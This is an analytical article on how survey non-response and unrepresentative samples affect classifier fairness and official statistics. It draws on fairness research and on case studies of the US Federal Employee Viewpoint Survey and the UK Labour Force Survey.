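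More seriously, the formula omits the error that remains when the cut-off is exactly right. Suppose x has a standard deviation of 1 and is centred on the true cut-off in both groups. With a noise level of 1, a perfect cut-off misclassifies 25% of people, because noise pushes them to the other side. With a noise level of 3, it misclassifies about 40%. This gap of 15 percentage points would remain even with unlimited data, but the formula gives a gap of zero.

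This omission affects how well the theorem explains the experiments. According to the formula, some share always equalises the groups. With 2,000 records, one group's outcomes would have to be about 14 times as noisy as the other's for that share to fall outside the tested range. A more plausible reason why the experiments found no equalising share for ethnicity or gender is a lasting difference in how predictable the groups are. The theorem and the experiments are only loosely comparable in any case, because the experiments measured AUC, which does not change when a cut-off moves.

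Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, had already explained such gaps by dividing each group's expected error into noise, which no model can remove using the recorded features; bias, which arises when a model is too simple to fit the group; and variance, which arises because a different training set would have produced a different model. The formula from Borza and colleagues describes only variance. More records reduce variance, a more flexible model can reduce bias, and only new features can reduce noise. Chen and colleagues prove that if noise differs between groups, no model can equalise their errors unless it has extra information or is less accurate than the best possible classifier. Deeper trees cannot reduce noise, so the improvement they brought suggests that much of the gap in Adult Income came from models too simple for one of the groups.

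### Evidence that more minority data helps

The early participants in the Framingham Heart Study, which began in Massachusetts in 1948, were almost all white, and the formula it produced for predicting heart disease was inaccurate for other populations. Borza and colleagues cite later work that kept the same risk factors but recalculated their weights from racially diverse cohorts. The new predictions were about equally good across racial groups, so the problem had been the missing data rather than the choice of risk factors.

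Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, made the general case for balanced data. They model the error for group g as:

error ≈ a/n_g^p + b/n^q + c

Here n_g is the number of training records from the group and n is the total from all groups. Adding records from any group shrinks the second term, but only records from the group in question shrink the first, and c does not depend on the size of the dataset. The theorem from Borza and colleagues amounts to keeping only the first term, with p equal to 1/2.

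If a and p are the same for every group, the training set that gives the lowest error across the whole population over-represents minorities. A group that makes up 10% of the population should make up 25% of the training set if p is 1, or 19% if p is 1/2. When training shares are close to population shares, adding a record from a small group reduces that group's error much more than adding one from a large group reduces the large group's error, which outweighs the small group's lower weight in the average.

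In experiments with a fixed number of records, overall error rose sharply when a group became scarce in two image datasets. In the dataset of animals and vehicles, this happened when animals made up less than 10% or more than 80% of the training images. In the dataset of skin lesions, it happened when patients aged 55 or over made up less than 20%. Shares mattered less in the three datasets without images, one of which was Adult Income. The fitted value of p for women there was 0.018, so a hundredfold increase in women's records would reduce the first term by only 8%. The two studies thus agree about Adult Income, although Rolf and colleagues emphasise the importance of representation and Borza and colleagues emphasise its limits.

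Rolf and colleagues also tested reweighting by group during training. Reweighting helped most when a group's share was very small, but it helped less than a better-balanced training set did. It had little effect on random forests (another method that combines decision trees) in the Adult Income data and in data on online courses, and it made predictions of book ratings worse.

The best share is hard to find in advance. The same researchers used pilot samples of 5,000 book reviews to choose the genre mix for a larger training set. Across ten pilots, the recommended share of one genre in a set of 40,000 reviews ranged from nearly 0% to 82%.

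Chen and colleagues found that more data could reduce unfairness, but much of their evidence concerns the dataset's size, not its composition. In the Adult Income dataset, the gap between men and women in false negative rates (the share of people with the outcome whom the model misses) fell by 40% when the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 records. They estimated that unlimited data of the same kind would leave a gap of about 0.04 in false negative rates and 0.08 in false positive rates. Predicted book ratings had larger errors for female authors, and Chen and colleagues estimated that collecting more reviews for the less represented gender might eliminate the gap.

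Their hospital data show that a group's size can be a poor predictor of how accurate a model is for that group. Among five ethnic groups, a model of deaths in intensive care had the lowest error for Hispanic patients, who made up 3.4% of the data, even though White patients made up 70.8%.

### When a group's share matters

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, tested this on seven datasets by removing 20%, 80% or all of a disadvantaged group from the training data. They left the test data unchanged. For comparison, they kept the whole group but introduced label bias by changing some of its favourable outcomes to unfavourable ones. The table gives the advantaged group's true positive rate minus the disadvantaged group's, averaged over ten runs.

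| Data and characteristic | Nothing changed | 80% of group removed | Whole group removed | 20% of favourable labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income, sex | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Adult Income, marital status | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| Reoffending, race | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| Community crime, race | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| Employment, race | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
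| Credit risk, age | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Chest X-rays, sex | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Skin conditions, skin type | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.16 |

Removing 80% of a group barely changed most of the gaps. Removing every woman from Adult Income widened the gap to 0.21, as did mislabelling a fifth of the high-earning women. When the labels were already biased, leaving the group out was sometimes no worse than including it. Ceccon and colleagues suggest that omission may even be preferable, but most of the supporting differences are smaller than their standard deviations.

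Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, looked for a way to predict which groups benefit from a larger share of the training data. They trained models on chest X-rays, skin images and online comments, then fine-tuned each model's final layer on 11 sets of equal size in which one group's share rose from 0% to 100%. According to the fitted trends, going from 0% to 100% raised accuracy for a group by 0 to 14 percentage points. For chest X-rays, the share of older patients had no effect. For skin images, the model was almost 10% less accurate on pictures from one source if the fine-tuning set included none from that source.

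How differently the model represented the groups internally helped predict who would benefit. Three common explanations did not: being rare in the original data, starting with poor accuracy, and having an unbalanced mix of outcomes. Alloula and colleagues measured the distance between the internal representations of people who had the same outcome but belonged to different groups, from 0 for identical representations to 1 for representations that never overlap. They proved that if this distance is at most ε, changing the groups' shares can alter a group's accuracy by no more than 2ε plus the change in overall accuracy. The proof assumes that the internal representation stays fixed.

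The distance was usually larger for technical differences, such as the angle of an X-ray, than for demographic ones. In two large radiology models, balancing the data by gender or race had little effect, while balancing by imaging procedure or angle raised average group accuracy by about 3 percentage points. In the main experiments, the models' original training had included all the groups, so a share of 0% did not mean that a model had never been trained on that group. When the researchers trained models from scratch, the same pattern held but the effects were stronger, and some trends were up to ten times as steep.

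The evidence is therefore less contradictory than it looks. When a model has to learn something specific to a group, it needs enough records from that group. Once it has enough, more records help only slightly. A group can have enough records even if it is a small percentage of a large dataset.

### From unequal response to unequal accuracy

None of these experiments simulated people deciding whether to respond. Borza and colleagues used the response factor λ only to measure representativeness, and set the group shares directly when training classifiers. The claim that response bias makes a classifier unfair therefore combines two separate results, one on how response rates change group shares and one on how group shares affect accuracy. If a minority makes up 20% of the population and majority members are ten times as likely to respond, the minority's share of the sample falls to 2.4%. That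 is about 49 people in a training set of 2,000, which might matter a great deal for a classifier trained on skin images and very little for one trained on Adult Income.

Picking records at random within each group also assumes the most favourable cause of non-response, because it leaves records that are typical of the group. If non-response depends on the outcome, the model learns a different relationship between the features and the outcome.

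In the earlier example, 6% of group B members with the outcome responded, compared with 26% of those without it. This difference multiplies the odds of the outcome among B respondents by 6/26. A model that fitted these respondents perfectly would give a B member with a true risk of 50% a predicted risk of 19%. A system that flags anyone with a predicted risk above 50% would therefore flag B members only when their true risk exceeded 81%.

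Recruiting more B members in the same way could restore B to 20% of the training set without correcting any of this. AUC within group B would not reveal the problem, because the model would still rank B members in the right order. An experiment that varies group shares and measures AUC therefore cannot detect the most harmful form of response bias.

### Fairness constraints on a biased sample

Developers can also require fairness during training, for example by allowing only a small difference between two groups' selection rates. A model can meet this requirement on its training sample but fail it in the population, because the people who respond may differ from others in their group.

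Suppose half of group A and a quarter of group B had long schooling. In both groups, 60% of people with long schooling respond, compared with 20% of everyone else. Long-schooled people then make up 75% of A's respondents and 50% of B's. Suppose a classifier selects 40% of the long-schooled people in A, 60% of those in B, and nobody else. It selects 30% of respondents in each group, but in the population it selects 20% of A and 15% of B.

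Du and Wu (2021), in *Robust Fairness-aware Learning Under Sample Selection Bias*, correct for this by reweighting the constraint as well as the training errors. Each record's weight is:

P(s = 1) / P(s = 1 | x, a)

Here s = 1 means the person is in the sample, x is their features, and a is their group. The numerator is the same for everyone, so this is the usual reweighting. A group's selection rate is the total weight of its selected members divided by the total weight of all its members, and the difference between the groups' rates must stay below a chosen limit. In the schooling example, the weighted rates are 20% and 15%, so the hidden gap becomes visible during training.

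The method requires that P(s | x, a, y) = P(s | x, a), where y is the outcome. This condition describes common-cause non-response in which every common cause is recorded. Every kind of person must also have a nonzero chance of being in the sample.

The condition that response does not depend on the outcome matters more for accuracy than for this constraint. Selection rates depend on features and group but not on true outcomes, so correct values of P(s = 1 | x, a) would recover them even if response depended on the outcome. In that case, the model would still learn the wrong risks, and a constraint on true positive rates could fail because those rates depend on true outcomes.

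To test their method, Du and Wu created a biased training set from the Adult Income dataset by keeping 70% of people with at least ten years of education and 30% of the rest. They estimated each person's response probability by comparing the training set with unlabelled data from the population, then trained the model to perform well under the worst errors those estimates might contain. They counted the model as fair if its selection rates for men and women differed by at most 0.05.

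| Logistic regression model | Gap in training data | Gap in test data | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness constraint | 0.134 | 0.123 | 78.8% |
| Ordinary constraint | 0.023 | 0.096 | 76.2% |
| Reweighted errors, ordinary constraint | 0.035 | 0.105 | 78.8% |
| Reweighted errors and constraint | 0.028 | 0.042 | 78.2% |

Reweighting the errors alone restored accuracy, but restoring fairness also required reweighting the constraint. Results on Dutch census data were similar, with a test gap of 0.099 under the ordinary constraint and 0.041 under the full method. Selection in the Adult Income test depended on education, which was available to the model, so the method's main condition held by design. Du and Wu leave cases where selection depends on the outcome to future work.

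Even a correctly weighted fairness constraint may not be worth imposing. Maity, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020) showed in *Does enforcing fairness mitigate biases caused by subpopulation shift?* that when group shares differ between the training data and the population, enforcing fairness can fail to improve performance in the population, or even worsen it. They also derived the exact conditions under which enforcing fairness leads to the best possible model.

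Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, found a similar harm without response bias. They studied Kamiran and Calders' method, which weights records so that group and outcome appear unrelated in the training data. It is also called "reweighting", but it does not correct for non-response. If 13.5% of a minority and 10% of the majority have an illness, and the minority is 20% of the sample, the method gives each ill minority member a weight of 0.79 and each ill majority member a weight of 1.07.

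In simulations with those rates and accurate records, the method narrowed the gap between the groups' false negative rates. About three-quarters of the narrowing came from missing more ill people in the minority, whose false negative rate rose by 6 percentage points, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so a developer who checked only accuracy would not have noticed the additional missed cases.

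## The US federal employee survey: when the answer affects who responds

Du and Wu tested their correction on a sample in which response depended on education, which the dataset recorded. An employer surveying staff satisfaction has a harder problem, because satisfaction may affect who answers and the employer doesn't know how satisfied the non-respondents are. Auerbach tries to measure this outcome-driven non-response in the US Federal Employee Viewpoint Survey (FEVS), using the dates people replied.

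The federal Office of Personnel Management (OPM) began the survey in 2002. In 2022 it invited every eligible employee of the participating agencies. Auerbach puts their number at about 1.7 million, while OPM's *Federal Employee Viewpoint Survey Results Governmentwide Management Report* (2022) gives 1,582,112, of whom 557,778 (35%) completed the survey. Federal guidelines call for an analysis of non-response bias when the expected response rate is below 80%.

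Auerbach looks at one satisfaction question with five possible answers. He counts respondents who chose one of the top two answers as satisfied and the rest, including those who gave a neutral answer, as unsatisfied. By this definition, 31% of respondents were unsatisfied.

The paper quotes the question about satisfaction with the organisation, but its figures probably come from the question about satisfaction with the job. OPM reported that, after weighting, 60% of employees were satisfied with their organisation and 66% with their job. Only the job figure matches the paper's weighted estimate that 34% were unsatisfied. This mix-up would change what the estimates refer to, but not how the method works.

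### Adjusting for known characteristics

OPM adjusts its results by poststratification, so that each group counts according to its known share of the workforce, which is possible because OPM has personnel records for everyone it invites. The weights use agency, subagency, supervisory status, sex, minority status, age group, length of service, full-time or part-time status, and location. An algorithm first merges groups of employees whose response rates do not differ significantly, and each respondent gets a weight of one divided by their group's response rate. OPM then uses raking, which adjusts the weights until the weighted totals match the real number of employees by sex, by subagency, and by minority status within each agency.

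In 2022, response varied much more by seniority than by race. According to OPM, supervisors and managers made up 12% of the federal workforce but 23% of respondents, so they were roughly 2.2 times as likely to respond as other staff. Members of minorities made up 39% of the workforce and 37% of respondents, so non-minority staff were about 1.1 times as likely to respond as minority staff. Someone who checked only the racial composition of the data would have found it close to representative.

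Weighting raised the unsatisfied share from 31% to 34%. An increase is unsurprising because senior staff were more satisfied and more likely to respond. In OPM's *2022 demographic report* (2022), 84% of senior leaders were satisfied with their jobs, compared with 65% of non-supervisors. But the weighted figure is correct only if respondents and non-respondents in the same group are equally satisfied.

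### How adjustment can create bias

Poststratification can also make an estimate worse. In Auerbach's hypothetical workforce, the true figure is 50%, but poststratification changes the estimate from 47% to 35%. The table shows how this would happen with 1,000 employees and 200 respondents.

| | Employees | Respondents | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied supervisors | 400 | 90 | 22.5% |
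| Unsatisfied supervisors | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| Satisfied non-supervisors | 100 | 16 | 16% |
| Unsatisfied non-supervisors | 400 | 4 | 1% |

Across the whole workforce, satisfaction hardly affects response: 21% of satisfied employees respond, compared with 19% of unsatisfied ones. Within each level of seniority, however, respondents differ greatly from their colleagues in satisfaction. Half of the supervisors who respond are unsatisfied, compared with 20% of all supervisors. Among non-supervisors, 20% of those who respond are unsatisfied, compared with 80% of the whole group.

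This is an example of collider bias. A collider is a variable that two other variables affect. Here, satisfaction and engagement both affect supervisory status. Comparing people with the same value of a collider can create a link between its causes. In this workforce, the engaged employees are the ones who answer the survey. Satisfied employees usually become supervisors whether they are engaged or not. Unsatisfied employees rarely do unless they are engaged. Of the 94 engaged ones, 90 are supervisors, compared with 10 of the other 406. As a result, 90% of unsatisfied supervisors answer the survey, compared with 1% of unsatisfied non-supervisors.

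Auerbach suspects that something similar happens in the real survey, because satisfaction may influence people's positions and work units, though not their age. His evidence is that weighting raised the estimate to 34%, while his own method puts the true figure at about 20%. But the same pattern could arise without collider bias. If unsatisfied people were more likely to respond in every group, weighting would not correct that error. It would still raise the overall figure by giving more weight to junior staff, who are less satisfied.

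### Estimating satisfaction from response times

The 2022 survey opened on 31 May and ran for six weeks. The share of each day's respondents who were unsatisfied fell from just under 35% at the start to just under 27% by the end. The share was higher on weekends and public holidays, but fewer than 2% of responses arrived on those days.

The simplest way to use this trend is to extend it. A third of employees responded in six weeks, while the unsatisfied share fell by 8 percentage points. If the other two-thirds had responded over the next 12 weeks and the decline had continued at the same rate, the share would have fallen another 16 points, to 11%. The average over all 18 weeks would have been about 23%.

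Auerbach's main method uses only what happened while the survey was open. If unsatisfied employees respond at a higher rate, they also run out faster, so their share of new respondents falls even if nobody's willingness to respond changes. How quickly it falls indicates how many unsatisfied employees there were to begin with. The method works as follows:

1. Assume that a certain share of the whole workforce is unsatisfied.
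2. For each day, subtract the people who have already responded to find how many satisfied and unsatisfied employees are left.
3. Divide the number of unsatisfied people who respond that day by the number of unsatisfied people left. Do the same for satisfied people.
4. Divide the first of these daily response rates by the second.
5. Try other assumed shares, and choose the one for which this ratio stays steadiest.

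The table applies these steps to a workforce of 1,000, using rounded figures from the survey. By the end, 103 unsatisfied and 230 satisfied employees have responded.

| Assumed unsatisfied share | Unsatisfied and satisfied employees at the start | Still to respond at the end | Ratio of response rates at the start | Ratio at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | 140 and 860 | 37 and 630 | 3.3 | 6.3 |
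| 20% | 200 and 800 | 97 and 570 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 34% | 340 and 660 | 237 and 430 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

If 20% of the workforce is unsatisfied, an unsatisfied employee who has not yet responded is about twice as likely to respond on any given day as a satisfied employee who has not. About 52% of unsatisfied employees and 29% of satisfied employees would have responded by the end of the survey. If 34% of the workforce is unsatisfied, the two groups must have been equally willing to respond at first, and satisfied employees must have become more willing than unsatisfied ones later.

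The full analysis adapts a standard model from survival analysis, the study of how long it takes for events such as deaths to occur. Medical researchers normally use the model to estimate the ratio of death rates between groups whose sizes they know, whereas this analysis estimates the group sizes. The fitted models gave an unsatisfied share of about 22%, with a standard error of 1 percentage point. Auerbach rounds this share to 20% in his conclusions.

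### How the estimate could be wrong

The method depends on the ratio staying roughly constant for long periods. When Auerbach let it change daily or weekly, the estimates became extreme and very uncertain. The data alone cannot show whether fewer unsatisfied employees were left to respond or whether they were becoming less willing to respond relative to satisfied ones.

Auerbach considers a steady ratio the simplest explanation, and points out that he found similar results across agencies and in both 2018 and 2023. But the ratio could also change in the same way every year. For instance, unhappy employees might answer as soon as the survey opens, while others wait for a reminder.

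The same basic pattern appeared in the 2011 survey. *Does the length of the fielding period matter?* (Sigman, Lewis and colleagues, 2015) compared employees who answered in the first two weeks with those who answered later. Using only the early responses would have lowered the government's overall satisfaction score by 1.3 points. Since 41% of respondents were late, this implies late respondents scored about 3 points higher than early ones.

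In the same study, the trend may reverse in some agencies. For agencies with few late respondents, the researchers' model predicted that ending the survey after two weeks would raise scores. They suggest that positive answers may peak early in such agencies and then decline, which could not happen if unsatisfied employees were always more likely to respond than satisfied ones by the same ratio. The evidence is weak because the predicted increases were at most 0.3 points.

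Members of minorities also made up a larger share of late respondents (39%) than of early ones (31%) in 2011. If these employees were more satisfied than others, the unsatisfied share would fall over time even if satisfaction had no effect on whether people responded. In 2022, 71% of Black employees and 67% of White employees were satisfied with their jobs. A gap of that size would explain only about 0.3 points of the 8-point decline.

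People who never respond are a more serious problem, because the method assumes that everyone would eventually answer if the survey stayed open. If half of the workforce never would, repeating the calculation with the rounded figures gives an unsatisfied share of about 28% for the other half, and the survey provides no information about the rest. Smaller differences in willingness can have a similar effect, because the most willing members of each group respond first. Auerbach expects such differences to matter little in so large a survey unless they are highly skewed, but a large sample reduces only random error.

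The timing of the responses is therefore better evidence that the survey over-represented unsatisfied employees than that their true share was 20%. The standard error of 1 percentage point covers only random variation, and different assumptions could change the estimate by much more.

### Predicting who will leave

Neither Auerbach nor OPM tested how this bias would affect a predictive model, so its effect has to be inferred. Suppose a personnel department uses survey answers to train a model that predicts which employees plan to take another job. Satisfaction is closely related to such plans. OPM found that 82% of employees who did not intend to leave were satisfied with their jobs, compared with 39% of those planning to take another federal job and 29% of those planning to take one outside the government.

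From the same figures, about 43% of unsatisfied respondents and 12% of satisfied respondents planned to take another job. If 34% of the workforce is unsatisfied, as the weighted survey suggests, about 23% of all employees plan to take another job. If only 20% is unsatisfied, and response depends only on satisfaction, about 18% do. In that case, a model trained on the weighted answers would overestimate the share of employees planning to take another job, even though every agency, age group and sex had its correct share of the training data.

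Including satisfaction as an input could correct this in principle, because respondents and non-respondents with the same level of satisfaction would be equally likely to plan to leave. But the employer doesn't know how satisfied the non-respondents are, so it couldn't use the model on them. It would do better to train a model on records of who resigned, which cover everyone. The bias could also distort comparisons between groups. For example, if dissatisfaction raised women's response rate more than men's, the model would overestimate women's plans to leave by more than men's.

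### The survey since 2024

OPM last ran the survey in 2024, when it invited 1,645,841 employees (OPM, *Federal Employee Viewpoint Survey Results Technical Report*, 2024). It cancelled the 2025 edition "to refresh the questions and to avoid prohibitive costs" (quoted in FedManager, *Federal Workforce Morale Tumbles in New Survey as OPM Questions Data*).

The Partnership for Public Service, a non-profit organisation, ran a replacement survey. MeriTalk reports that 11,083 federal workers took part and that the score for satisfaction and engagement was 32 out of 100. The Partnership based its weights on OPM's approach but had no list of employees, and it warns that the results are not directly comparable with earlier ones. OPM's director, Scott Kupor, dismissed the survey because only 0.5% of the workforce responded. Whether unhappy employees were more likely to take part matters more than the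 small number of respondents, because demographic weights could not fully correct for that difference.

In July 2026, Kupor's memo *Annual Employee Survey Administration Requirements* (2026) made each agency responsible for running its own survey. OPM formally ended the FEVS in November, as Wagner reported in *OPM formally ends FEVS in favor of agency-specific surveys* (2026). The final rule requires agencies to conduct their surveys by the end of the year, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Federal employee viewpoint survey ends as OPM tells agencies to run their own* (2026).

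OPM's *Employee Survey Playbook* (2026) lets agencies decide whether to weight their results. If response rates are low or uneven, it recommends comparing the demographic characteristics of respondents with those of everyone surveyed. This check would not detect whether people with the same characteristics respond at different rates depending on what their answers would be. The ten required questions no longer include one about employees' overall satisfaction.

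Changing who runs the survey could affect who answers. The Partnership for Public Service's *OPM Dismantles Centralized Federal Employee Survey, Abandoning Workplace Accountability and Transparency* argues that employees face a greater privacy risk now that OPM, a neutral third party, no longer holds the data. If unhappy employees became more reluctant to respond to their own agency, measured satisfaction would rise even if nobody's opinion had changed.

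Agencies must send OPM each respondent's answers, but the playbook's list of required data does not include the time of each response. Auerbach's method needs only the answers, their times and the number of eligible employees. An agency that recorded those times could therefore use the method even on an anonymous survey, as long as nobody answered twice.

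## The UK Labour Force Survey: when the reference data lose respondents

OPM had a personnel record for every federal employee it invited, so it knew which groups were missing from its survey. The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) has no equivalent records for the Labour Force Survey (LFS), which covers the whole country. The ONS knows which addresses it selected, but not who lives there or whether they have jobs. It therefore weights the people who answer to match estimates of the UK population, and those estimates can also be wrong.

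The Labour Force Survey (LFS) is the main source for the UK's rates of employment, unemployment and economic inactivity. People are economically inactive if they are not working and are either not looking for work or not available to start, like most students and pensioners. Each household gets five interviews, three months apart.

### Falling response and partial recovery

Lynn's *Why are some people missing from UK surveys?* reports that the survey's response rate fell from over 80% in the 1980s to just under 50% in 2013 and less than 15% in mid-2023. Most of the recent fall came after 2019, when the rate was 39%, according to City AM's *New labour force survey could be delayed to 2027 amid falling participation*. Based on published ONS figures, the dataset for July to September 2023 contained about 44,200 people, compared with 84,100 at the end of 2019. Both totals include people whose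 answers ONS carried forward from an earlier interview.

In October 2023, ONS suspended its statistics from the survey after low response raised concerns about whether respondents represented the population, according to the UK statistics regulator's *Update report Labour Force Survey Transformation* (OSR, 2026). On 24 October, ONS published just three experimental figures, for employment, unemployment and inactivity, derived from tax and benefit records. The Institute for Employment Studies had to drop its usual analysis because there were no underlying data for different groups (*October Labour Market Statistics*, 2023). ONS resumed the survey's statistics on 5 February 2024, using more recent population information (McKeown, *How ONS is improving the Labour Force Survey*, 2024). Publications based on the survey lost their status as accredited official statistics.

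To win back respondents, ONS raised its payment to households from £10 to £50, hired more interviewers and resumed face-to-face interviews, according to Economics Observatory's *labour market statistics whats been going wrong*. It also selected more addresses, so the number of respondents recovered much further than the response rate. In January to March 2026, the dataset contained 80,078 people, but ONS puts the response rate at 25.5%, or 29.1% if households with carried-forward answers count as responding. The margins of error for employment and inactivity are back to their pre-pandemic width, but they measure only random error, not bias from nonresponse.

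The first of these rates fell to 23.4% in April to June, according to EconoTimes' *UK Survey Improvements Likely Raised Employment Growth Estimates Temporarily* (2026). A staffing error left the survey short of telephone interviewers in May. ONS ran simulations and found that the error had little effect on the headline rates.

ONS plans to replace the LFS with the Transformed Labour Force Survey, which people will mostly complete online. McKeown and Lambert (2026), in *The road ahead for the Transformed Labour Force Survey*, report that the new survey was not ready in July 2026. The next full assessment is due in July 2027, and the switch could follow that November. Until then, ONS has to run both surveys, which reduces the quality of each. Moving online could change who is missing from the data. Lynn points out that web surveys can exclude people who have poor sight, limited literacy or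 no internet access, and recommends offering other ways to respond.

### Who stops responding

In early 2026, outright refusals made up 63% of unsuccessful LFS cases in Great Britain, and failures to make contact another 15%. Response rates varied from 35% in the South West of England to 23% in London and 20% in the West Midlands conurbation. The sample has more people over 55 and fewer under 24 than it did before the pandemic.

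The repeated interviews show who drops out. ONS compares people who first took part in early 2025 with those who were still responding a year later. Its percentages imply that about half of them remained, with large differences between groups:

| Group at first interview | Still responding a year later |
|---|---|
| Aged 60 to 69 | 63% |
| Economically inactive | 59% |
| Employees | 48% |
| Unemployed | 45% |
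| Aged 20 to 29 | 41% |
| Living in Inner London | 41% |
| In a household of six or more | 32% |

Inactive people were therefore about 1.2 times as likely as employees to stay in the survey. Part of this difference reflects age, since many inactive people have retired, and weighting by age corrects that part. But Lynn notes that interviewers also struggle to reach people who live alone and work long hours or commute far. So a busy worker and an unemployed person of the same age, on the same street, may have very different chances of taking part.

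During and after the pandemic, ONS also recorded households as refusals if they had not responded in two consecutive rounds, and did not try to interview them in the next round. It did this to save interviewers' time and ended the practice in December 2025.

Even when a household responds, more than a third of the responses for people aged 16 and over come from someone else in the household. The share is 43% for people from ethnic groups other than White and 36% for White people. If these second-hand answers are less accurate, the survey has more label error for minorities, in addition to gaps in who takes part.

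### Comparing the survey with payroll records

UK employers report wages to HM Revenue and Customs through the Pay As You Earn system, so these tax records include employees whether or not they answer surveys. In *Measuring up*, Corlett and Slaughter (2024) report that by 2024 the LFS showed over a million fewer workers than the trends in other sources implied. They attribute the gap to lower response and to the way the Office for National Statistics weighted the data to the population. The weighting can make the number of workers too low even if the survey gets the employment rate right, because the number is the rate multiplied by the estimated population.

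The Resolution Foundation's *Get Britain's Stats Working* (2024) estimated that the survey's employment rate was also too low, possibly because workers had become less likely to respond than other people. By combining payroll and self-employment data, the think tank calculated that the survey had underestimated employment growth since 2019 by 930,000 workers, The Independent reported.

A comparison of totals cannot separate non-response from differences in definition. ONS therefore linked individual survey records to payroll records, as described in *Building a clearer picture of the labour market* (McKeown and Ayoubkhani, 2026). It identified employees in both sources, allowed for differences in definition, and recalculated the survey weights to match the payroll total. This addresses non-response that depends on the outcome being measured, which the usual weights cannot do because they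 are based on age, sex, location and housing tenure. Payroll totals contain information about the outcome itself, including for people who never responded.

For people aged 16 to 64 in Great Britain, the new weights raised the estimated employment rate by 0.8 percentage points at the start of 2024, or roughly a third of a million people. The correction was smaller than the Resolution Foundation's estimate suggested, and it made little difference throughout 2025. McKeown and Ayoubkhani describe the work as a proof of concept that does not establish the true level of employment.

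The new weights lowered the estimate of inactivity but had much less effect on the estimate of unemployment. A simplified calculation shows why. The starting figures are invented but close to recent UK rates, and in the second column, everyone who is not on a payroll has 3.2% less weight.

| Per 1,000 people aged 16 to 64 | Original weights | Weights matched to payroll |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 650 | 661 |
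| Self-employed | 100 | 97 |
| Unemployed | 40 | 39 |
| Inactive | 210 | 203 |
| Employment rate | 75.0% | 75.8% |
| Unemployment rate | 5.1% | 4.9% |

The unemployment rate is the unemployed share of people who are working or looking for work. The correction barely changes it because unemployed people are a small group and lose only 3.2% of their survey weight. Payroll records do not distinguish unemployed people from inactive people, so this method would not reveal whether unemployed people were less likely to respond. The drop-out figures suggest that they may be, so the small correction is weak evidence that the survey measured unemployment well.

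### A bias that changes direction

The study, published by ONS, found that the survey appeared to under-represent employees in 2019, over-represent them from mid-2020 to the end of 2021, and then under-represent them again. The over-representation may have arisen because lockdowns made workers easier to find at home. Auerbach's method assumed that the ratio between two groups' response rates stayed steady for six weeks. In the LFS, the ratio between employees' and other people's response rates seems to have gone from below one to above one and back within a few years, so no single correction factor would have worked throughout.

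Earlier studies also disagreed about the direction of the bias. ONS linked the LFS to benefit and income records and found that households with someone on a payroll had a notably higher response rate. A study that used census records found a similar bias in the opposite direction.

A changing bias creates false trends. If a survey understates the employment rate by 0.8 percentage points one year and measures it correctly the next, the measured rate rises by 0.8 points even if the true rate hasn't changed. A model trained on both years to forecast employment would be fitted to this false increase.

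Something like this may have happened in 2026. The survey showed 314,000 more employees in June to August than a year earlier, while payroll records showed 92,000 fewer, according to EconoTimes. ONS said more employed people were now responding, which had probably raised the survey's estimates of employment growth temporarily. But the linked study found little bias in 2025, so a further rise in employees' response could mean the survey now over-represents them. The study's data end in December 2025, so it cannot test this.

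### Whom payroll records miss

ONS considers payroll data the most reliable measure of the number of employees, but the data cannot replace the survey because they leave out self-employed people and any wages that employers don't report. ONS (2023) also notes that payroll data contain no information about people who are out of work or why they aren't working. In early 2026, employees made up only 52% of the survey's responses for people aged 16 and over. A developer who trained a model on payroll records alone would have complete data on most employees but none on the people in the other 48% of responses.

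Payroll records are more useful as a check on the survey's count of employees. Matching the survey to the payroll total corrects that count, but estimates for self-employed people still rely on the assumption that those who responded resemble those who didn't.

### Weighting to the wrong population

Researchers use official surveys and censuses to correct or judge many other datasets. Some have used census data to weight the volunteers in UK Biobank, a large health study, and others have built fairness benchmarks from the US government's American Community Survey. An error in the official figures carries over into all such work.

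Suppose that in the earlier two-group example, where the outcome rate is 10% in A and 30% in B, an official source wrongly puts B at 15% of the population instead of 20%. Even if response does not depend on the outcome, the weighted estimate falls below the true 14%:

0.85 × 10% + 0.15 × 30% = 13%

The error equals the mistake in B's share multiplied by the difference between the groups' rates: −5 percentage points × 0.20 = −1 percentage point. If A and B had the same rate, the wrong share would not bias the overall estimate, but the number of B members with the outcome would still be too low, at 450 per 10,000 people instead of 600.

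Comparing the weighted data with the official source would not reveal the problem, because B would make up 15% of both. An adaptive recruiting algorithm with the same target would stop recruiting B members too early.

A real census is unlikely to undercount such a large group this badly. To reduce B's share to 15%, it would have to miss 29% of B while counting everyone in A. Lynn cites an estimate that the 1991 UK census missed 572,000 people, or about 1% of the population. If everyone missed in a 1% undercount belonged to B, the census would miss 5% of the group and put its share at 19.2%. The weighted estimate would then be 13.8%, compared with the true 14%.

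For smaller groups, the error could be much larger. The 1991 undercount was greatest among men aged 20 to 34 and in inner cities. Many people blamed a new local tax on individuals, which gave residents a reason to stay off official lists. Whatever the tax's effect, this suggests that a census can have the same kinds of gaps as the surveys it is supposed to correct.

Official population figures also become less certain between censuses. The LFS weights now use population estimates for 2022, which ONS projects forward using assumptions about later changes. Migration is especially hard to allow for. During the pandemic, the LFS showed a larger fall in non-UK nationals than payroll records did for employees, and ONS concluded that the survey had probably overstated the fall significantly. ONS used further analysis of the payroll data to help reweight the survey.

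The problem can arise even if the population total is correct. ONS does not list nationality among its main weighting characteristics. If foreign nationals stop responding, weighting by age, sex and area compensates by giving more weight to UK nationals with the same characteristics. The survey then shows fewer foreign nationals and correspondingly more UK nationals, although neither group has changed in size.

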